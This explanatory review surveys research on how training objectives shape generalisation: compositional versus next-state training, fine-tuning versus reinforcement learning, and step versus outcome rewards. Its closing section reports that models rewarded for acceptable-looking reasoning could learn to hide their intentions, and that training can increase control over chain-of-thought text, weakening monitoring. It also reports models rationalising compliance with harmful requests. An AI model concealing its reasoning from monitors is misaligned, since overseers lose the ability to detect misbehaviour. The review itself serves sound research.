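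Suppose the training data show that L takes 2 to 1 but never show what R does to 1. Anyone who knows that L and R are inverses can work out that R takes 1 to 2. The model is not given this constraint and has to learn it from other transitions.

The worlds in the main experiments had 1,024 states. In the inverse worlds, L was a random one-to-one mapping and R its reverse, so the numbering of the states gave no clues. The researchers held out 5% of the transitions, choosing ones that the constraint and the remaining transitions fully determined. They then trained models on paths through the remaining transitions, in two ways. For the path in which two left turns lead from 3 to 2 and then to 1, the inputs and targets are:

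| Training | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Next-state | 3 L | 2 |
| | 3 L 2 L | 1 |
| Compositional | 3 L | 2 |
| | 3 L L | 1 |

The paths and targets are identical. Compositional training hides the intermediate state 2 from the input but still trains the model to predict it, so it is also a form of intermediate supervision.

Under next-state training, transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models all fitted the training transitions but did no better than chance on the held-out ones. They failed on constraints involving inverse actions, commuting actions (whose order makes no difference) and composition (where one action equals two others in succession). Under compositional training with two-action paths, average accuracy across these constraints was 96%. Next-state training could handle only the trivial constraint that two actions are identical.

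The models trained on next-state prediction often behaved as if that trivial constraint held everywhere, although the training data contradicted it at almost every state. In 64% of their errors, they gave the state that a different action would have led to. Models trained compositionally did this in 36% of their errors.

Hiding a state helps so much because the model then has to carry the result of one action into the next. With the 2 visible, the model can find the final 1 by looking up a single transition, so it can fit all its data by storing about 2,000 separate facts. Correct prefixes allow a similar lookup on path-star graphs. With the 2 hidden, paths that turn left and then right also show the constraint, because their target is the state where they started, as in 3 L R, which has the target 3. Detkov and Thomson likewise argue that visible states let a model solve each step locally,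 while hidden ones make it combine information across actions. Their evidence comes from the models' answers, and they did not reconstruct the circuits that produce those answers.

The idea predates transformers. *Traversing Knowledge Graphs in Vector Space* (Guu, Miller and Liang, 2015) represented each entity in a network of facts as a vector and each relation as a matrix. The models could follow several relations by multiplying the matrices, without looking up the entities in between, and the paper proposed training them on such paths.

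### Larger models and more training

Enlarging the transformer did not make next-state training generalise to held-out transitions. On the inverse world, models from 0.33 million to 5.6 million parameters all scored 100% on training transitions but 0.2% to 0.4% on held-out ones, or less than one correct answer out of about 100. Longer training and larger worlds, with up to 8,192 states, did not help either. On the largest world, a compositionally trained transformer of the same size scored 97%.

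This is memorisation with almost no generalisation, but it doesn't show that next-state training overfits more as models grow, because the smallest model already failed completely. The results probably differ from those on Kazemian and colleagues' automata because their data were more diverse. Each of their sequences followed a new rule, whereas a monoid world stays the same throughout training.

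With compositional training, transformers also fitted the training data long before they generalised. On the inverse world, a transformer predicted every training transition correctly after 1,200 updates but took 16,000 to get half the held-out ones right. Generalising also required many examples of the constraint. On a composition world, accuracy was 11% when 128 training transitions satisfied the constraint, 62% with 512 and 93% with 922.

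### Images and sentences

Detkov and Thomson next trained world models, which predict what an agent will see after it acts, in a simulated three-dimensional environment. The agent could move left, right, forward or back, and each path had two moves. Opposite moves cancel and the order of two moves doesn't matter, except when the agent bumps into something, and they tested the models only where no collisions occurred. Since a small move changes the image only slightly, they also measured how well simply shifting the pixels would predict the new image.

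The language experiments used pretrained models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on facts about 512 renamed people. Both conditions used ordinary next-token prediction and differed only in wording. In one, sentences named the person in between, as in "Ana's parent is Ben, whose parent is Cara". In the other, they left Ben out, as in "Ana's parent's parent is Cara". Leaving out the name also removed it as a prediction target, so both conditions included single facts as well.

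| Test | Intermediate state shown | Intermediate state hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Images, opposite moves | 50% | 83% |
| Images, order of moves | 51% | 93% |
| Numbered positions, opposite moves | chance | 94% |
| Numbered positions, order of moves | chance | 98% |
| Language models, inverse relations | about 1% | 45% |
| Language models, composition | about 1% | 73% |
| Language models, parent and child | failed | failed |

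The two figures of about 1% are a single average over both tests. Shifting the pixels scored 41% and 44% on the image tests, so models that saw the intermediate images had learned little beyond visual similarity. Replacing the images with position numbers removed the visual similarity, and the models' accuracy fell to chance.

The language results are more mixed. The composition test asked for a grandparent. The training sentences never used the word "grandparent" for the tested pair, but they did include two-step paths that led to the right person under either wording. When the researchers removed such paths in a monoid world, accuracy under compositional training fell from 92% to 50%, so the 73% may depend partly on these paths. Next-state training failed with or without them.

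Parent and child are not true inverses, because a parent can have several children. Going from Ana to her parent and back to a child may lead to Ana's sister. The researchers tested this in artificial family trees. With one child per parent, compositional training reached 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 63% when parents had a 10% chance of a second child, and to at most 3% when the chance was 75% or more. Parents in the language experiment had 2.5 children on average.

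### Constraints that do not spread

Compositional training also failed on periodicity, where repeating an action a fixed number of times returns to the start, as four right turns do. Detkov and Thomson tried cycles of three, four and five actions with paths of up to eight, and every model stayed at chance. Many of these paths were long enough to complete a cycle, so short paths were not the reason, and the failure remains unexplained.

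Even for constraints the models could learn, accuracy fell quickly when one missing fact depended on another. Suppose the actions F (forward) and R (right) commute, and the known facts are that F takes 1 to 0, R takes 0 to 2, and R takes 1 to 3. From 1, F then R leads to 2, so R then F must also lead to 2. Since R takes 1 to 3, F must take 3 to 2. This inference takes one round, so its proof depth is 1. If the model first had to infer one of the three facts, the depth would be 2.

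After training on two-action paths, a transformer got 95% of depth-1 transitions right, 49% at depth 2, 15% at depth 3 and 5% at depth 4, and its accuracy was at chance beyond that. Training on longer paths with more hidden states improved accuracy. Four-action paths raised it to 95% at depth 2, but accuracy on the deepest transitions levelled off at about 20%.

The order in which models learned the missing facts suggests that they built on earlier inferences. With four-action paths, accuracy reached half its final level after 26,000 updates at depth 1, 50,000 at depth 2, 102,000 at depth 3 and 236,000 at depth 4. Only 3% of correct inferences came before the model had inferred the missing facts they depended on, compared with the 11% expected if timing mattered but the dependencies between facts did not.

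### Learning a missing entry from its consequences

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, found a related effect in cellular automata. He excluded some entries of an automaton's rule table from the loss wherever they occurred, so the model never received a correct answer for them. A wrong guess could still increase the loss by corrupting neighbouring cells at later steps, which were included in the loss.

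For this to teach the model anything, it has to build later predictions on its own earlier ones. Gray trained a two-layer transformer to predict four successive states, feeding its predicted probabilities back in as input. As in compositional training, the correct intermediate states were targets but not inputs. In one automaton with 32 patterns, he hid the outputs of eight:

| Training | Accuracy on hidden entries | Successful runs |
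|---|---|---|
| Four steps, feeding back probabilities | 96.7% | 10 of 10 |
| Four steps, rounding each prediction to 0 or 1 | 65.5% | 1 of 10 |
| One step | 63.1% | 0 of 10 |
| Always guessing the most common hidden output | 62.5% | |

With one step, the loss contained no information about the missing entries, and the model did about as well as a constant guess. Rounding the predictions also mostly prevented learning, even though the model still built on its own output. For the model to learn, the error at a later step apparently has to pass back smoothly through the earlier predictions. Compositional training allows this automatically because the hidden state stays inside the network.

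Gray also used a parity rule over three neighbouring cells, for which copying the answer from the most similar pattern is always wrong. The transformer recovered the missing entry in 8 of 80 runs after 50 passes over the data. With 220 passes on entries that had failed at first, it succeeded in 47 of 60.

A small informal experiment suggests that counting fewer tokens in the loss can also help. Eight-layer transformers read a series of symmetries of a triangle and had to give the result of applying them in order. When the loss covered every token, including the random symbols in the question, a model showed no sign of computing the intermediate results. In a model whose loss at first covered only the answer, most of those results appeared in the activations, one after another through the layers, and removing them where the model used them ruined its accuracy. The model kept this method after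 the loss was extended to every token. One possible reason for the difference is that predicting the question takes up positions the model could otherwise use for intermediate computation. Success depended on the random starting parameters, so this is weak evidence.

### Following a procedure and inferring a fact

These results are compatible with the experiments in which written steps improved generalisation, because the tests require different things. To predict an automaton four states ahead, a model applies one rule four times. It already has the rule or can infer it from the context, and written steps help it apply the rule.

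A held-out transition in a monoid world, such as what R does to 1, is only one step long, so there is no intermediate state to write down, and the model hasn't learned the transition itself. The visible states hurt during training by letting the model fit each transition without relating it to the others. The same next-state model learned every transition in its training data, so it should be able to follow a long path of these transitions by writing each state in turn.

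Gray's work includes both kinds of problem. In a second task, the model saw the numbers in a short calculation and had to work out which two operations connected them, then apply the second operation to a new number. It had seen each operation in training, but never the pair used in the test. Across the four pairs that Gray analysed in detail, accuracy averaged 53% when the model learned to write the intermediate results and 21% when it did not. Writing the steps helped here because the new problem combined operations the model already knew.

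In the family relations example, writing an intermediate state helps when the question spells out the steps. If the question asks for the parent of Ana's parent, writing the intermediate answer, "Ben", splits it into two facts the model has learned. If it asks for Ana's grandparent instead, the model first has to infer from other examples that a grandparent is a parent's parent.

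## Imitating worked solutions and training on rewards

In most of the experiments so far, the model learned from steps that someone else had written. Developers also train language models on solutions the models write themselves, giving more weight to those that earn a reward. Many researchers believe this generalises better than imitation, but the evidence depends heavily on the training data used for each method.

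### From a given solution to a sampled one

Supervised fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model to predict the next token, using questions with worked solutions. The loss is computed over the solution tokens.

In reinforcement learning, the model samples the solution itself and a scoring rule gives it a reward r, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A standard method called REINFORCE multiplies the next-token loss by the reward minus the average reward. For a question x and a sampled solution y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, this gives

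−(r − average reward) × [log P(y₁ | x) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)].

Training then makes solutions with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. Two common variants change only the weight each solution gets. STaR discards the unsuccessful solutions and runs ordinary next-token training on the rest. GRPO samples several solutions to the same question and weights each by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. If only one of four solutions is correct, it gets a weight of about 1.7 and the others get about −0.6 each.

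| Training | Target tokens | Visible earlier tokens | Weight on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | given solution | given solution | 1 |
| STaR | model's own solution | model's own solution | 1 if rewarded, otherwise 0 |
| REINFORCE and GRPO | model's own solution | model's own solution | same for the whole solution, positive or negative |
| Process reward | model's own solution | model's own solution | can differ from step to step |

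The model trains on its own earlier tokens, so it no longer sees only correct prefixes during training. But it can learn only from solutions it happens to write. If none of its attempts earns a reward, the rewards don't show it how to improve.

The methods in the first three rows assign one weight to a whole solution, so an outcome reward also reinforces errors that happen to cancel out. A process reward could penalise those errors.

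### Rare long solutions to parity

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis and colleagues explain how training on a reward can succeed where imitation stalls. Each question is 50 random bits, and the answer is their parity, which is very hard to learn from answers alone. A fraction p of the training examples list every running parity, and the rest give only the answer. The loss excludes the question's tokens. The models were small GPT-2-style transformers trained on 12.8 million freshly generated examples, so repetition could not cause overfitting.

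With p at 75%, the model soon learned to write the steps and answer correctly. With p at 25% or less, it did no better than chance under greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token. The switch came at about one third. The researchers measured this threshold on 25-bit strings and also proved it for a simpler linear model.

Below the threshold, the model had still learned the procedure. When the researchers sampled from its predicted probabilities, it wrote a long, correct solution with probability p and a short guess the rest of the time. At p = 25%, its sampled responses break down as follows:

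| Response | Probability |
|---|---|
| All the running parities, ending in the correct answer | 25% |
| The first bit of the question, then stop | 37.5% |
| The opposite of the first bit, then stop | 37.5% |

A long solution also begins with the first bit, because that is the first running parity. This makes the first bit the most likely opening token, at 62.5%. The model stops there in 37.5% of all outputs and continues in 25%, so under greedy decoding it stops, and the first bit matches the parity of all 50 only half the time. Greedy decoding stops after the first bit whenever (1 − p)/2 is greater than p, or p is below one third. When sampled, the model is right 62.5% of the time, since the long solutions are always right and the guesses are right half the time.

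Reinforcement learning changes the proportions. If training keeps only the correct solutions, all the long ones survive but only half the short ones do. The share of long solutions then rises from p to

2p/(1 + p).

One round raises it from 25% to 40%, already above the threshold. Starting from 5%, four rounds are enough, raising it to 9.5%, 17%, 30% and then 46%. In the experiments, greedy accuracy rose from chance to 100% with a tiny fraction as many examples as the first stage, and responses grew from 1 token to 50.

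Responses grow longer here because long ones earn rewards more often. The usual explanation, that hard problems need more computation, doesn't apply to parity, which a shallow transformer can represent without writing any steps.

The reward amplified a procedure the model had already learned from next-token training. When Tsilivis and colleagues switched to rewards too early, responses sometimes became longer without becoming correct. With p at 5%, reinforcement learning was unreliable after 20,000 updates of next-token training and worked more often after 50,000. The test used new 50-bit strings, so it doesn't show that rewards help a model extend the procedure to longer strings.

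The one-third threshold depends on the mixture of data. One 15-bit version included traces that skipped every other running parity. With 10% full traces and 35% partial ones, next-token training alone produced a model that answered correctly with medium-length responses. Adding a length penalty to the reward led to short, accurate responses if the model had already learned the partial format, but made training fail if applied earlier.

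Models sometimes learned even when the traces contained errors. In one experiment, each running parity had a 10% chance of being wrong, and the error carried forward. After 50 steps, the final answer in the data was correct only about half the time. Some combinations of reward method and sampling temperature still produced a model that solved new strings. The researchers do not explain this result.

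### Multiplication and Llama models

Parity needs little computation, so Tsilivis and colleagues repeated the experiment on multiplication. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on 808,000 problems, some with the full working. When few examples included the working, greedy accuracy stayed near zero after next-token training, but reinforcement learning could then raise it to about 100%. In the hardest setting, with seven-digit numbers and working in only 10% of examples, the models did not learn to produce the working in any of three next-token training runs. Reinforcement learning then had almost no correct answers to reward, since a guess at the product of two seven-digit numbers is right about once in 10¹⁴ attempts.

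They also fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 base model on half of a set of grade-school maths problems, keeping the worked solution in only 5% of examples. Accuracy improved over 30 passes but levelled off below that of a model fine-tuned with all the solutions. When they switched to GRPO on the other half of the problems, the model quickly reached that level, even after only one pass through the fine-tuning data. Its early responses were mostly short and wrong, and its later ones resembled the rare worked solutions.

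The model then improved beyond the fully supervised baseline, and its responses no longer resembled the fine-tuning data. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that it was using what it had learned in pretraining. Some models improved under reinforcement learning without writing longer responses, even when the fine-tuning data contained no worked solutions. For a harder set of competition problems, the researchers used Llama models already trained as assistants, which had probably been trained on those problems before release. The Llama results therefore fit the parity mechanism at first, but they don't show how much of the total gain that mechanism explains.

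### The claim that fine-tuning memorises

The best-known comparison of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) on unfamiliar problems is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). They used an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that accepts text and images.

In their card game, the model must combine four cards to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt includes the new rule. With a king, a jack and two 2s, the training answer could be 10 + 10 + 2 + 2. Under the test rule, the same sum comes to 28, so the model needs another equation, such as 13 + 11 + 2 − 2.

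In the navigation task, the model follows directions through city streets. It trains on compass directions such as "north" and is tested on relative ones such as "left". Separate tests changed the task's appearance, with red cards in place of black ones or routes in cities other than New York. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model and, in the rule tests, used equal amounts of computation.

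| What changed in the test | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card values, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Type of direction, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Type of direction, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Card colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| City | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The effect has the same direction in every row, but the title overstates some of the results. After reinforcement learning, the model still failed about 85% of the card problems with new values. The navigation rule tests measure accuracy per step, and guessing among a handful of relative directions would score far above the fine-tuned model's 1.3%. That model was probably still answering with compass directions. If so, the test measured a failure to switch vocabulary as well as any loss of spatial skill.

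Besides using a reward, reinforcement learning let the model make several attempts, with its earlier answers and a checker's comments added to the input. On the card game, accuracy under the new rule rose by 5.99 percentage points when the model was allowed ten attempts and by 0.48 when it was allowed one. Chu and colleagues consider this checking a key reason their method generalises. The result is therefore clearer evidence for reinforcement learning with feedback and revision than for a change of loss alone.

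Reinforcement learning still depended on fine-tuning. Every run on the text version of the card game failed without an initial fine-tuned model, because the base model wrote long, unstructured responses from which the checker could not extract an answer. Runs that started from a heavily fine-tuned model also failed, because the model kept applying the training rule. As in the parity experiments, the reward could only reinforce what the model already produced.

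### Longer training and better solutions

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that such failures don't follow from the fine-tuning objective. They point out that Chu and colleagues trained without long reasoning traces, and that other studies stopped training early, used uneven solutions or chose weak models. In their own experiments, they fine-tuned pretrained models on 20,480 maths problems with the ordinary next-token loss, using only traces with correct answers, written by a stronger 32-billion-parameter model.

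After one pass through the data, they saw the familiar pattern of a large gain in maths and weak or negative effects elsewhere. But they continued for eight passes, and on several tests outside maths, performance first fell and then rose above that of the original model. Responses became much longer during the dip and shorter during the recovery. Takanami and Pehlevan tried to explain this dip with their model of gradient descent.

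Ren and colleagues next varied the data. The table shows results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model after eight passes. The "final solutions" come from the same responses as the long traces, with the exploratory reasoning removed. The human-written solutions were often short and sometimes skipped steps. The last row uses traces from Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic to reach a target number.

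| Fine-tuning data | Competition maths (AIME) | Coding | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Long traces | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Final solutions only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Human-written solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown traces | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

The loss function was the same throughout, but the effect on coding ranged from a gain of 17.6 points to a drop of 17.1. Someone who tested only the human-written solutions would conclude that fine-tuning damages performance on everything else. The Countdown result is the most informative, because the game involves almost no mathematical knowledge beyond arithmetic. Its traces contain a lot of trying, checking and backtracking, and Ren and colleagues suggest that these habits are what transfers. But the longer traces also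 supply many more target tokens than the final solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the habits.

Repeating examples also improved results, whereas simple overfitting would have worsened them. In runs of 640 updates with the same batch size, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on the competition problems, compared with 48.0% for one pass over 20,000. Clear overfitting appeared only when Ren and colleagues doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and trained for 16 passes.

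Among Qwen3 models from 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters, larger models benefited more. The largest made broad gains, while the smallest barely improved or got worse and kept writing long responses. This conflicts with the idea that next-token training overfits more as models grow. But size alone did not determine the gains. A 20-billion-parameter model from another family, which started out weaker at reasoning, improved only from 53.7% to 54.5% on an easier maths test after training on Countdown traces.

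Fine-tuning on long traces made models much more likely to comply with harmful requests, while fine-tuning on the final solutions alone changed them far less. Rationalisations for answering, such as that the purpose was educational, appeared in 67.3% of responses after training on long traces, 31.0% after training on final solutions and 6.3% before fine-tuning.

Ren and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with GRPO on the same 14-billion-parameter model and questions, for the same number of updates. Fine-tuning did better on all five reasoning tests. They do not claim a general advantage, because the two methods used different amounts of computation and GRPO is sensitive to its settings. Fine-tuning also used solutions from a stronger model, while under GRPO the model had to generate its own.

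These results are compatible with those of Chu and colleagues because the tests differ. Learning to check its work from maths traces can help a model on a coding problem, whereas learning to count the king as 10 leads to wrong answers when the king counts as 13. Fine-tuning can teach a model habits that help in new subjects and still make it rigid about a rule that never varied in its training data. A direct test would be to fine-tune one model on long traces that apply several card rules, train another with reinforcement learning, and compare them on a new rule.

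### Rewarding steps or answers

Outcome rewards can reinforce bad reasoning. Tsilivis and colleagues reproduce one group of 32 attempts from their Llama experiments, in which the model had to find a girl's age. Only one attempt got the right answer, 13, and it earned 100 points even though its only reasoning was a statement that the model could not solve the problem. Most of the others earned 10 points for using the correct format.

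Process rewards should avoid this, and early results were encouraging. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues found that feedback on steps and feedback on final answers gave similar final-answer accuracy on grade-school problems. Getting the steps right, however, required feedback on the steps or a learned scorer that imitated that feedback. Among solutions with correct final answers, their best system reduced the share with faulty reasoning from the previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%.

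In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) trained a scorer on about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. When choosing among many sampled solutions to competition problems, it picked a correct one 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a scorer trained on final answers. The researchers did not use either scorer to train the model that wrote the solutions, so this is evidence about selecting them.

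Later results on rewarding steps during training are mixed. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur and colleagues, 2024) rewarded steps that made success more likely, and reported that reinforcement learning then needed five to six times fewer samples than with outcome rewards. But DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model (2025) mainly with automatic checks of final answers for reasoning tasks. It reported that steps are hard to define and judge, and that a model can learn to exploit a trained scorer.

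The newer comparisons by Tsilivis and colleagues and by Chu and colleagues don't settle the matter, because their rewards give one score to a whole response. One of the parity rewards required every step to be correct, but it didn't identify which step was wrong. This reward worked about as well as one based on the final answer, except that STaR became unstable with the final-answer reward at high sampling temperatures.

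Scoring the steps may also make them less useful to people who read them to detect misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI says it keeps automated graders from seeing the chain of thought during this training, so they cannot reward its individual steps. This is probably because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks acceptable could learn to hide its intentions and still misbehave.

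Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough to keep it informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought. It concludes that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their chain of thought, though it calls the measures behind this conclusion imperfect.
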